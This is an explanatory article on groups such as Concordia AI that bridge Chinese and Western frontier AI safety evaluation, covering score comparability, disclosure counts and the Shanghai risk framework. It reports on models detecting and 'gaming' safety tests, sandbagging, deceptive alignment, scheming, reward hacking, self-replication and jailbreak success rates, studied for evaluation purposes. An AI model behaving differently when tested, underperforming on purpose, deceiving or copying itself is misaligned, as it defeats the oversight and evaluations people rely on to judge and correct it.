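# Organizations that connect Chinese and Western AI safety evaluation

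## Why Chinese and Western safety tests are hard to compare

Developers, governments and independent researchers test advanced AI models to find out whether they could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Evaluators in the United States, the United Kingdom and China mostly work separately, with different questions, scoring rules and publication practices. A few organizations share knowledge between the two sides by translating documents, running Chinese and American models through the same tests, assessing models for developers, and bringing evaluators together. The best known is Concordia AI in Beijing, which runs a public platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models. In November 2026 it published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer, had commissioned.

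Safety scores from different sources often mean different things, mostly because of practical differences in how people run the tests. These organizations spend much of their effort on this problem.

### What a frontier risk evaluation measures

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. A frontier risk evaluation tests whether such a model's capabilities or tendencies could contribute to severe harm. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In others, experts attack the model by hand, or novices attempt a task with and without the model's help.

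Most of these tests measure capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, describes three approaches common among the large Western developers that belong to this industry body. The least demanding is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it probably adds little biological risk. If the comparison is inconclusive, evaluators can test for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The most demanding approach is to simulate a large part of the threat from end to end and measure how much the model raises people's success rate.

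A model's propensity, or what it tends to do, can differ from its capability, or what it is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers. Self-replication could contribute to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Success rates on the tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute had no evidence that any model released up to October 2025 had attempted self-replication spontaneously. The same models would therefore look alarming or harmless depending on whether a test measured only capability or only propensity.

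Evaluators also test a model's safeguards, which include its training to refuse harmful requests and the guardrails around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs. They try to get past these safeguards, often with a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model ignore its safety training. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

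A capable model with strong safeguards and a weaker model with none may pose similar risks for different reasons. Anyone who gives each model a single score has to decide how to weigh capability against safeguards, as Concordia AI does for its platform's Risk Index.

### One model, several scores

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about opening a bicycle lock whose owner has lost the key. The task is harmless, but it looks enough like theft that a cautious model will refuse some questions. The figures below are invented. Each row after the first changes one thing about the test.

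| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Refused or blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, no tools, refusals count as wrong | 60 | 15 | 25 | 60% |
| Same answers, refusals left out of the total | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |
| Version of the model trained to refuse less | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Web search switched on | 70 | 5 | 25 | 70% |
| Chinese prompts | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50% |
| Filter placed in front of the model | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% |

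The same underlying model scores anywhere from 45% to 80%, depending on the setting. An evaluator interested in safeguards would use the refusal column instead and rank the settings in a different order.

Refusals also make real test scores harder to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal to engage, or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging"). Some developers keep a "low-refusal" version of a model solely for testing, reasoning that a motivated attacker could soon remove the refusals anyway. Outside evaluators seldom get such a version of a closed model and are usually limited to black-box testing, in which they see only inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, they can remove the filters and retrain the model themselves. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight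 and the leading American ones are closed, so an evaluator may end up comparing a Chinese model without guardrails to an American model with them.

The tools a model is given can affect its test results as much as its refusals do. The UK AI Security Institute compared models with and without scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools and break a task into steps. On a benchmark of software engineering problems, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, though the gap later narrowed. Two laboratories that report results on the same benchmark may therefore have tested quite different systems.

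The concern that language affects test results is more of an inference. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several wordings because phrasing can affect the result, and translation changes the wording of every question. Translation may also change how often a model refuses, if its safety training covered one language more thoroughly than the other. The size and even the direction of the effect could differ between models, so evaluators cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

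Even under identical settings, results can be hard to compare because some models recognize that they are being tested. This evaluation awareness can change how they behave. Neo Research, a Singapore-based evaluation laboratory, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 60% on evaluation awareness, The Next Web reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026) wrote in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. If two models recognize a test at different rates, a difference in their behavior on it may be a poor guide to how they would differ in ordinary use.

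In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that their behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. If that is right, a Chinese model's good score on a standard benchmark gives little assurance that the model is safe, whoever ran the test.

### Who tests models

Developers do much of the testing, since they have the fullest access. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and how the results affect release decisions. Some also invite third-party evaluations, which someone other than the developer designs and runs. METR, an American nonprofit, is one of the better-known third-party evaluators.

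Outside evaluators invited to test a model do not always have the right to publish their results. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' terms in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Some evaluators could publish without approval once the model was released, while others had to let the company review and possibly redact their work. OpenAI published agreed excerpts in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models, and made the final decision about what to include.

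Britain and the United States each have a government institute for AI safety testing. Britain's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. It tests their cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, skills relevant to loss of control, and safeguards. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

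The two institutes also test Chinese models together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a later Moonshot model and includes a benchmark of how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Small differences in setup are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But the institutes did not name the American models, which makes it harder for a Chinese laboratory to repeat the comparison.

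State-linked bodies conduct much of the AI safety testing in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024. It works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. Companies that register for the 2026 round can receive certificates, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. ChinAI found several of CAICT's earlier tests intriguing and noted that they had identified high risks. Most of the published results were anonymized, however, so readers could learn that a model had failed but not which one.

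Private groups also publish benchmarks. SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese benchmarking group, published its first safety benchmark in September 2023, before CAICT published its own, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, which reviewed whether such projects had kept up with new models.

In many of these Chinese tests, "safety" covers more than severe harm. CAICT's platform has checked for gender bias, violent content and offenses against "public order and morality", along with a few items closer to loss of control, such as whether a model appeals for rights of its own. China's national standard for generative AI services, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has provisions on personal information and copyrighted works in training data. CSET thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts were.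 When Chinese authorities began work on a state-led safety benchmark in July 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the concerns were data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes confidently. A Chinese model can do well on tests like these without being tested on whether it could help with a cyberattack.

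At least some Chinese and Western evaluators test for the same risks, but they lack a way to compare their results. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study of roughly 100 pages. The newsletter Import AI found the study's choice of risks and its results similar to those of Western laboratories. China also has a network of safety institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the network's official backing mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions.

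### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers publish very few safety results, which makes comparison harder. In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis released a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It covered 857 model releases from 2021 to September 15, 2026. Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

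*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports that another 16 models received results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. Together with the nine that had results at launch, this leaves six of the 31 without a reported date. Of the nine sets of results available at launch, four dealt with the model's behavior. Only three documents covered cyber or biological capabilities, the tests closest to what a Western frontier framework calls for. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, 93% of releases had no published result.

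The count measures only published testing, and companies may also test privately. SemiAnalysis required a concrete result tied to a particular version of a model, so an anonymized CAICT result would not count. The 857 releases, spanning almost six years, very likely include many small or specialized models that nobody would put through a full frontier evaluation. A count limited to each company's flagship models might show a larger share with published results. The reported figures also lack a matching count for American developers, so they do not by themselves show how far apart the two countries are.

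Fewer than one release in 25 in the count came with a result that a foreign evaluator could look up, and for most of those results the evaluator still would not know which language, tools and refusal rule were used. This may be changing. Around the start of December 2026, after the count had closed, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, in the state-run Global Times.

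### Four jobs for a bridging organization

An organization that wants to narrow these gaps can do four things. The most basic is to translate concepts as well as words. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a reader who sees it in a document title cannot tell whether the subject is dangerous capabilities, data protection or censorship. Concordia AI's translations and its reports on Chinese AI safety are the main examples of this work. The risk framework it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory is also partly a translation, because it sets thresholds for severe risks in a form that Western developers already use.

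Models' safety scores are comparable only if the models were run through the same tests under the same settings, so translating the results is not enough. Concordia AI's monitoring platform is designed to run such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) instead grades the safety practices of American and Chinese companies. Both kinds of comparison can be done without a developer's cooperation, but the evaluator then sees only what is public or what a black-box test reveals.

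Evaluators who test a model for its developer can get better access, but the developer is then their client, which creates a new difficulty. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro can be judged against the terms on which evaluators work for American companies.

The remaining task is to bring evaluators from both sides together to agree on methods before anyone runs a test. International dialogues and technical workshops on shared testing serve this purpose. If they succeed, both sides will follow the same rules on matters such as how to count a refusal or which tools to allow, and two laboratories will be able to compare results without either handing over its model.

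## Concordia AI's translation and reporting between China and the West

Concordia AI is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. The organization was active by 2023. That year, according to Concordia AI's later account in English, Tse moderated a panel at an international forum whose topics included evaluating frontier models.

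Concordia reports on AI safety in China and takes part in it. For English readers, it publishes a newsletter and a recurring report on the state of the field. It also keeps a database of Chinese technical papers on AI safety. The database held more than 700 papers by early 2026, according to an issue of the newsletter, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Inside China, Concordia tests models, hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and belongs to a working group that drafts national standards. Tse is an expert member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. The alliance helps CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, recruit companies for its tests. These positions probably give Concordia's staff a view that foreign analysts lack, but they also mean that Concordia sometimes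 reports on bodies its own staff belong to.

### The newsletter and the reports

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, came out about every two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote most of the recent issues, which covered topics such as ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Longer items usually explain a document's background, then its content, then its implications. This makes it fairly easy to tell a Chinese official's view from Concordia's interpretation.

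The *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover longer periods and sort evidence into policy, technical research, industry practice, China's international positions, and expert and public views. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk drawing on the 2024 edition, Kwan Yee Ng divided policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards.

A severe risk can appear in official advice and then be left out of the more authoritative standard that follows. In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee, advised AI providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. Ng noted that the advice came without concrete testing requirements. The committee began turning the document into a national standard that May, but the first draft did not specify long-term risks. The final versions of China's first national AI security standards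 also concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

The latest edition of the report appeared on July 14, 2026, with an interactive website. It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two years earlier, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had found an average of nearly 15 a month. Over those two years, the number of research groups Concordia considered important rose from 11 to 28, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

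Comparing single months with a six-month average is rough, but the growth is too large for that to explain. Chinese AI research as a whole has also been expanding, and the count doesn't show whether safety's share of it has grown.

Chinese evaluations have also moved closer to Western ones since 2025. CAICT's benchmark update in early 2025 covered only hallucinations, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026, CAICT released a second version that added frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* described this version as the most comprehensive overhaul so far.

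TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI reported in the same issue that at the group's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's evaluation results. Countries would have to agree on evaluation settings, whose differences now make scores hard to compare. Concordia has since joined the group.

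### A CAICT report in English

On November 24, 2025, CAICT released a long report in Chinese on AI safety, along with security tests of 15 open-source coding models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered both in one item, which begins by explaining CAICT's central role in national standards, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments. Most readers in China would already know this, but foreign readers would need it to judge whether the report was likely to matter.

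According to the item, CAICT asked models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". On the writing tasks, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, and resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time.

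Concordia's writers concluded from these figures that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. That seems fair, but the item gives no success rate for non-experts working without a model, so readers cannot tell how much the models helped.

Concordia left out details that appeared in another English account of CAICT's tests, by Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI. Ding reported that nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, and that CAICT had released the evaluations in July, four months before the report. He also warned that CAICT had withheld the names of the models behind most of its results. Concordia did not include this warning and wrote that CAICT had published "full results", so a reader might expect to be able to look up the two high-risk models.

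Ding also picked out two findings that are not in Concordia's item. In a joint test, CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, involved "sensitive categories". CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. Researchers at Peking University had found a prompt that made the same model reason endlessly.

Omitting the Peking University finding makes little difference to the picture of CAICT's priorities. Omitting the finding about sensitive categories matters more, because it seems to concern content control, which Western frontier evaluations generally do not test. Without it, CAICT's work looks somewhat more like that of a Western safety institute than it is. However, Concordia did report CAICT's own remark that Chinese evaluations focus more than foreign ones on compliance with domestic laws, policies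 and values. Concordia may also have worked from a different file, since it gives the report's length as 58 pages and Ding gives it as 40.

### Terms that resist translation

The hardest word to translate is *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". Ding often writes "safety/security", which is awkward but keeps both meanings, while Concordia's writers usually choose one. Their list of TC260's priorities for 2026 includes "agent safety", "AI safety guardrails" and "AI application security classification and grading", although the Chinese word is very probably *anquan* in all three.

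Neither solution shows an English reader how much political content *anquan* can cover. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample safety questions marketed as a supplement to a national standard and written with help from a key body in drafting that standard. Some test whether a model will say that advocating human rights can threaten state power, or that academic research can be a form of "terrorism and extremism". A model that gave the expected answers would score well on *anquan*, but a Western evaluator might count the same answers as a fault.

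CAICT and Concordia appear to use "frontier risk" differently. CAICT's report divides frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness, and illustrates the second with AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. In its comments on the report, Concordia uses the term in the broader Western sense, which includes cyberattacks. CAICT's coding tests therefore concern a frontier risk in Concordia's sense but apparently not in CAICT's. The rating "controllable" could also mislead readers. Both English accounts list it before "low", so it is probably the mildest grade, but in English a controllable risk could be a serious one that has been contained.

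Word choice can also affect how alarming an official text seems. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival in a *zhineng baofa*. The usual English translation is "intelligence explosion", a term Western writers use for AI rapidly improving itself. According to jacquesthibs's post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Both translations keep the warning about survival, but only "intelligence explosion" implies that *Qiushi* has adopted a particular Western theory of how the danger would arise.

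### What Concordia carries into Chinese

Concordia publishes the results of its model tests in Chinese and English, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* notes. Tse co-edited a Chinese book on global perspectives on AI governance for Tongji University Press. The Chinese Academy of Sciences organized a Chinese-language volume on AI in science, and Concordia's staff contributed the section on bioethics and biosecurity. Concordia also brings foreign experts to speak at its conferences in China. Speakers at the 2026 forum in Shanghai included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

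Concordia's regular reporting is still mostly from Chinese into English, and some of it is spoken. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees.

The imbalance is partly due to a difference in need, since many Chinese specialists already follow Western work without an intermediary. Ding found that another Chinese report, from CAICT, the industry alliance and two ministries, cited a German research center's paper on jailbreaks, an international list of security flaws in language models, and Stanford University's AI Index. Few Western evaluators could read CAICT's reports without a translation. The flow into Chinese may also be larger than it looks, because advice given inside a standards committee leaves little public record.

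### Whether the selection overstates Chinese concern

Concordia AI looks for Chinese statements about severe AI risks, so a reader who follows China only through its work could easily conclude that such statements are typical. The opening summary of its newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* lists a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, and a few lines later one scholar's argument that existential risk from AI is a matter of national security. Both belong in a newsletter on AI safety, but the summary gives little sense of how much less the scholar's view matters than the Politburo's.

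Concordia also argues for a position. AI safety is "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated" and international coordination is quite possible, according to the introduction to Carnegie Council's interview with Tse and Ng, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Official behavior has not always fitted that account. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). These reactions don't necessarily show indifference, because a government can worry about AI and still distrust a rival's proposal to slow down. Later that month Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must stay under human control.

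The newsletter's main strength is that it reports unwelcome evidence prominently. CAICT's report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" because CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium. Concordia could have exaggerated Chinese concern by quoting only the words "very high severity", but it put the medium-low ranking in the summary at the top of the issue. It also described the report's omission of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as surprising, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

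Other issues contain similar cautions. When the China AI Safety and Development Association claimed government backing, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* pointed out that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. *AI Safety in China #23* noted that new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. In spring 2026, the newsletter covered a proposal for a national AI law and two state media articles that argued against passing one.

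Outside researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment saw "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about AI safety, but left major questions open about exactly what those concerns were. A year later, it found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while investing heavily in AI. This agreement is reassuring, but the findings may not be fully independent of Concordia's work, since Western publications such as *Nature* and *The Economist* cite Concordia.

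A specialist's selection can also correct underestimates of Chinese safety testing. Ding concluded in 2025 that CAICT's safety testing was shrinking to little more than hallucination tests, but later acknowledged missing the detailed tests of coding models, which Concordia had reported in issue 24.

The newsletter therefore seems useful for learning what particular Chinese documents contain, but is a poor guide to how common their concerns are. Estimating that requires starting from everything an institution produces, including documents that don't mention safety. SemiAnalysis did this for model releases when it counted published safety results.

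## The risk framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Besides reporting on Chinese AI safety, Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which released the first version at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The framework explains how a developer can look for severe risks in a model, decide how much risk is too much, and act on the result. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about the conference, calls it China's first comprehensive framework of this kind.

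The laboratory's state backing and its director Zhou Bowen's role at TC260 give the framework more official weight than Concordia could alone. The laboratory also trains models, including one designed to reason more safely. Concordia and the laboratory issued version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. That November, Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.ai published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It follows the same stages and identifies where the main framework's methods fail once anyone can download a model.

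### From a risk to a release decision

The framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. In the first stage, a developer lists the ways its model could cause severe harm. The laboratory's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts these into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgments, for example in safety-critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widespread AI and the institutions around it, so they can arise even when no single model is especially dangerous.

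The developer then sets thresholds. Red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines give early warning of them. In the first version of the framework, yellow lines were concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to an intolerable outcome.

Each scenario combines a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability (E-T-C). The deployment environment is the setting in which the model operates, including its users, the systems it connects to, the law and any human oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the scenario to happen. Tse and colleagues advise developers to focus on bottleneck capabilities, those that most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

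Analysis is the stage at which developers test whether a model has crossed a yellow line. They should do this before development, before deployment, and again after release. Evaluation then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger protections, authorization and controlled deployment.
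- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The framework uses "evaluation" to mean judging test results, as general risk-management standards do, whereas AI researchers usually use the word for the tests themselves.

The mitigation stage aims to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For a model in the yellow zone, a developer might verify users' identities, filter inputs and outputs, and oversee where customers deploy the model. The developer then reassesses the risk and repeats the process if necessary. Governance covers the risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability meant to make sure all this happens.

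### The method applied to cyberattacks

In a hypothetical example, a developer preparing to release a model that is good at programming identifies cyber misuse as a risk. It sets the red line at an attack that shuts down hospitals across a region, then works backward to a scenario that could lead to one. In this scenario, a criminal group without expert hackers (the threat source) gives the model hacking tools and an internet connection, and nobody monitors what it does (the deployment environment). The model then breaks into a defended network unaided (the enabling capability). The developer makes this scenario its yellow line.

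Next, the developer tests the model on a simulated network. If the model fails despite good tools and repeated attempts, the developer may place it in the green zone. If it succeeds, the developer could restrict access to verified customers, block suspicious requests and test again with these protections. The model would be just as capable, but the deployment environment would be safer, and the remaining risk might be acceptable. If the tests suggested that the model could bring about the hospital attack itself, the developer would suspend the release.

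Most of the difficulty is in choosing the scenario and deciding what counts as success, so two developers could follow every stage correctly and still reach different decisions.

### The AI-45° Law

Zhou first presented his "45-degree law" at the World AI Conference in 2024. On a graph of AI safety against capability, the two increase at the same rate along the 45-degree line. The "law" is a goal for developers rather than a claim that safety keeps pace with capability.

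A later paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), explains that models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while more advanced ones would face stricter safety checks. A developer would therefore have some warning, and ideally some time to improve safety, before its model reached a red line.

The 45-degree rule works better as a slogan for balanced progress. Nobody can apply it literally, because capability and safety have no common unit and changing the scale of either would change the angle. The rule has some appeal to officials. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, presented it as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

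### What the framework borrows and what it adds

Western companies had been publishing similar frameworks for almost two years. The Frontier Model Forum traces the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such policies. The 2024 paper proposed the yellow line as an extension of existing approaches such as Anthropic's policy.

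Western researchers also used the term "red line", but with a somewhat different meaning. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses it for the point at which tests suggest that a system is approaching an unacceptable level of risk and the developer must pause. In the Shanghai framework, the red line is the unacceptable outcome itself, and the yellow line is the early warning. A test result that triggers a red line under the first definition might therefore only put a model in the Shanghai framework's yellow zone, so the statement "no model crossed a red line" can mean different things in the two systems.

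The order of the stages comes largely from general risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses a similar order, planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, which it bases on two international standards, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. The Shanghai framework adds a separate stage for thresholds and a final one for governance. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had set a close Western precedent five months earlier with *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They combined established risk management with AI companies' newer practices because they thought the companies' own frameworks lacked rigor.

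The Shanghai framework's scope is more distinctive, as it covered persuasion, collusion between AI agents, accidents and systemic risks from the start. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most company frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behavior, though several companies added sections on manipulation and other risks in 2025. E-T-C overlaps with the threat modeling that Western developers already do. It mainly adds the deployment environment as an explicit part of the threshold, so that a judgment about a model always includes how people will use it.

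The framework also differs from the company policies because it is a guideline for other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rules for themselves, and outsiders can check whether they keep them. When Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI place another company's model in the red zone, they have no power to suspend it.

### The July 2025 tests

Shanghai AI Lab published a long technical report alongside the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers eight Chinese and ten Western models, including DeepSeek R1, several of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The newsletter Import AI compared the study's findings to those of Western laboratories. The testers measured general capabilities with OpenCompass, a Chinese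 evaluation platform, and Inspect AI, software from the UK AI Security Institute.

The report covers seven risk areas.

| Risk area | What the tests examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Hacking challenges and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge and troubleshooting of laboratory protocols | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
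| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
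| Self-replication | Copying a working version of the model onto other machines | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign a zone for collusion because it is a systemic risk, which cannot be judged from a single model's capabilities. In the report, newer models also had gradually declining safety scores for cyber offense, persuasion and collusion. The zones hide this warning sign because a model can stay in the green zone for cyber offense while its safety gets worse.

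The report's result for uncontrolled AI research comes from a test for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real objective during development. The name could lead readers to think the test measures whether a model could carry out AI research beyond human control. A green result is reassuring about deceptive alignment but provides little information about how much AI research a model could do.

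The yellow results for persuasion raise a more practical problem. The framework calls for controlled deployment in the yellow zone, but only five of the 18 models were closed. If most of the 18 were in the yellow zone, at least five of those were open-weight models that anyone could already download. Tse and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the main framework's yellow-zone measures depend on control that a developer gives up when it releases the weights.

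Their companion framework deals with this by moving the decision earlier. It recommends that developers set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models and judge them by what a well-resourced attacker could extract through further training. Models in the yellow zone should get a staged or restricted release. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations. The companion framework also adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. The same model could then be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defenses and unacceptable in one without them, even though its weights would be available in both.

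### Concordia's part in each document

Concordia AI is a full co-author of the framework, including its lines and zones, but had a smaller part in the tests. The 2025 technical report lists Shanghai AI Laboratory as its institutional author, and its requested citation gives only that name. Concordia AI said at the time only that its technical staff had "contributed" to the report.

Publications do not always distinguish the framework from the risk analysis. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits both organizations with both documents. The laboratory's February 2026 update cites both organizations for an experiment on persuading people, but the section number it gives matches the technical report.

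The update lists all 21 authors, including Zhou, under Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its acknowledgments thank Concordia only in connection with the 2025 documents. Concordia therefore shares responsibility for how the framework defines a dangerous model, but the laboratory alone is responsible for the 2026 test results.

### The February 2026 update

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 of the models available by the end of January 2026, eight Chinese and five Western. It updates five of the seven risk areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks.

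The largest new test was an expanded version of PACEbench, a benchmark of autonomous cyberattacks with 32 simulated environments. Each model had hacking tools and up to five attempts at each challenge. The overall score, shown here for three of the ten models with published scores, is a weighted average across four scenarios.

| Scenario | Environments | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
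|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known flaw on one machine | 17 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.350 |
| Several machines, often including secure ones | 7 | 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.050 |
| A chain of attacks through a network | 5 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| A flaw behind a modern firewall | 3 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Overall** | **32** | | **0.335** | **0.280** | **0.153** |

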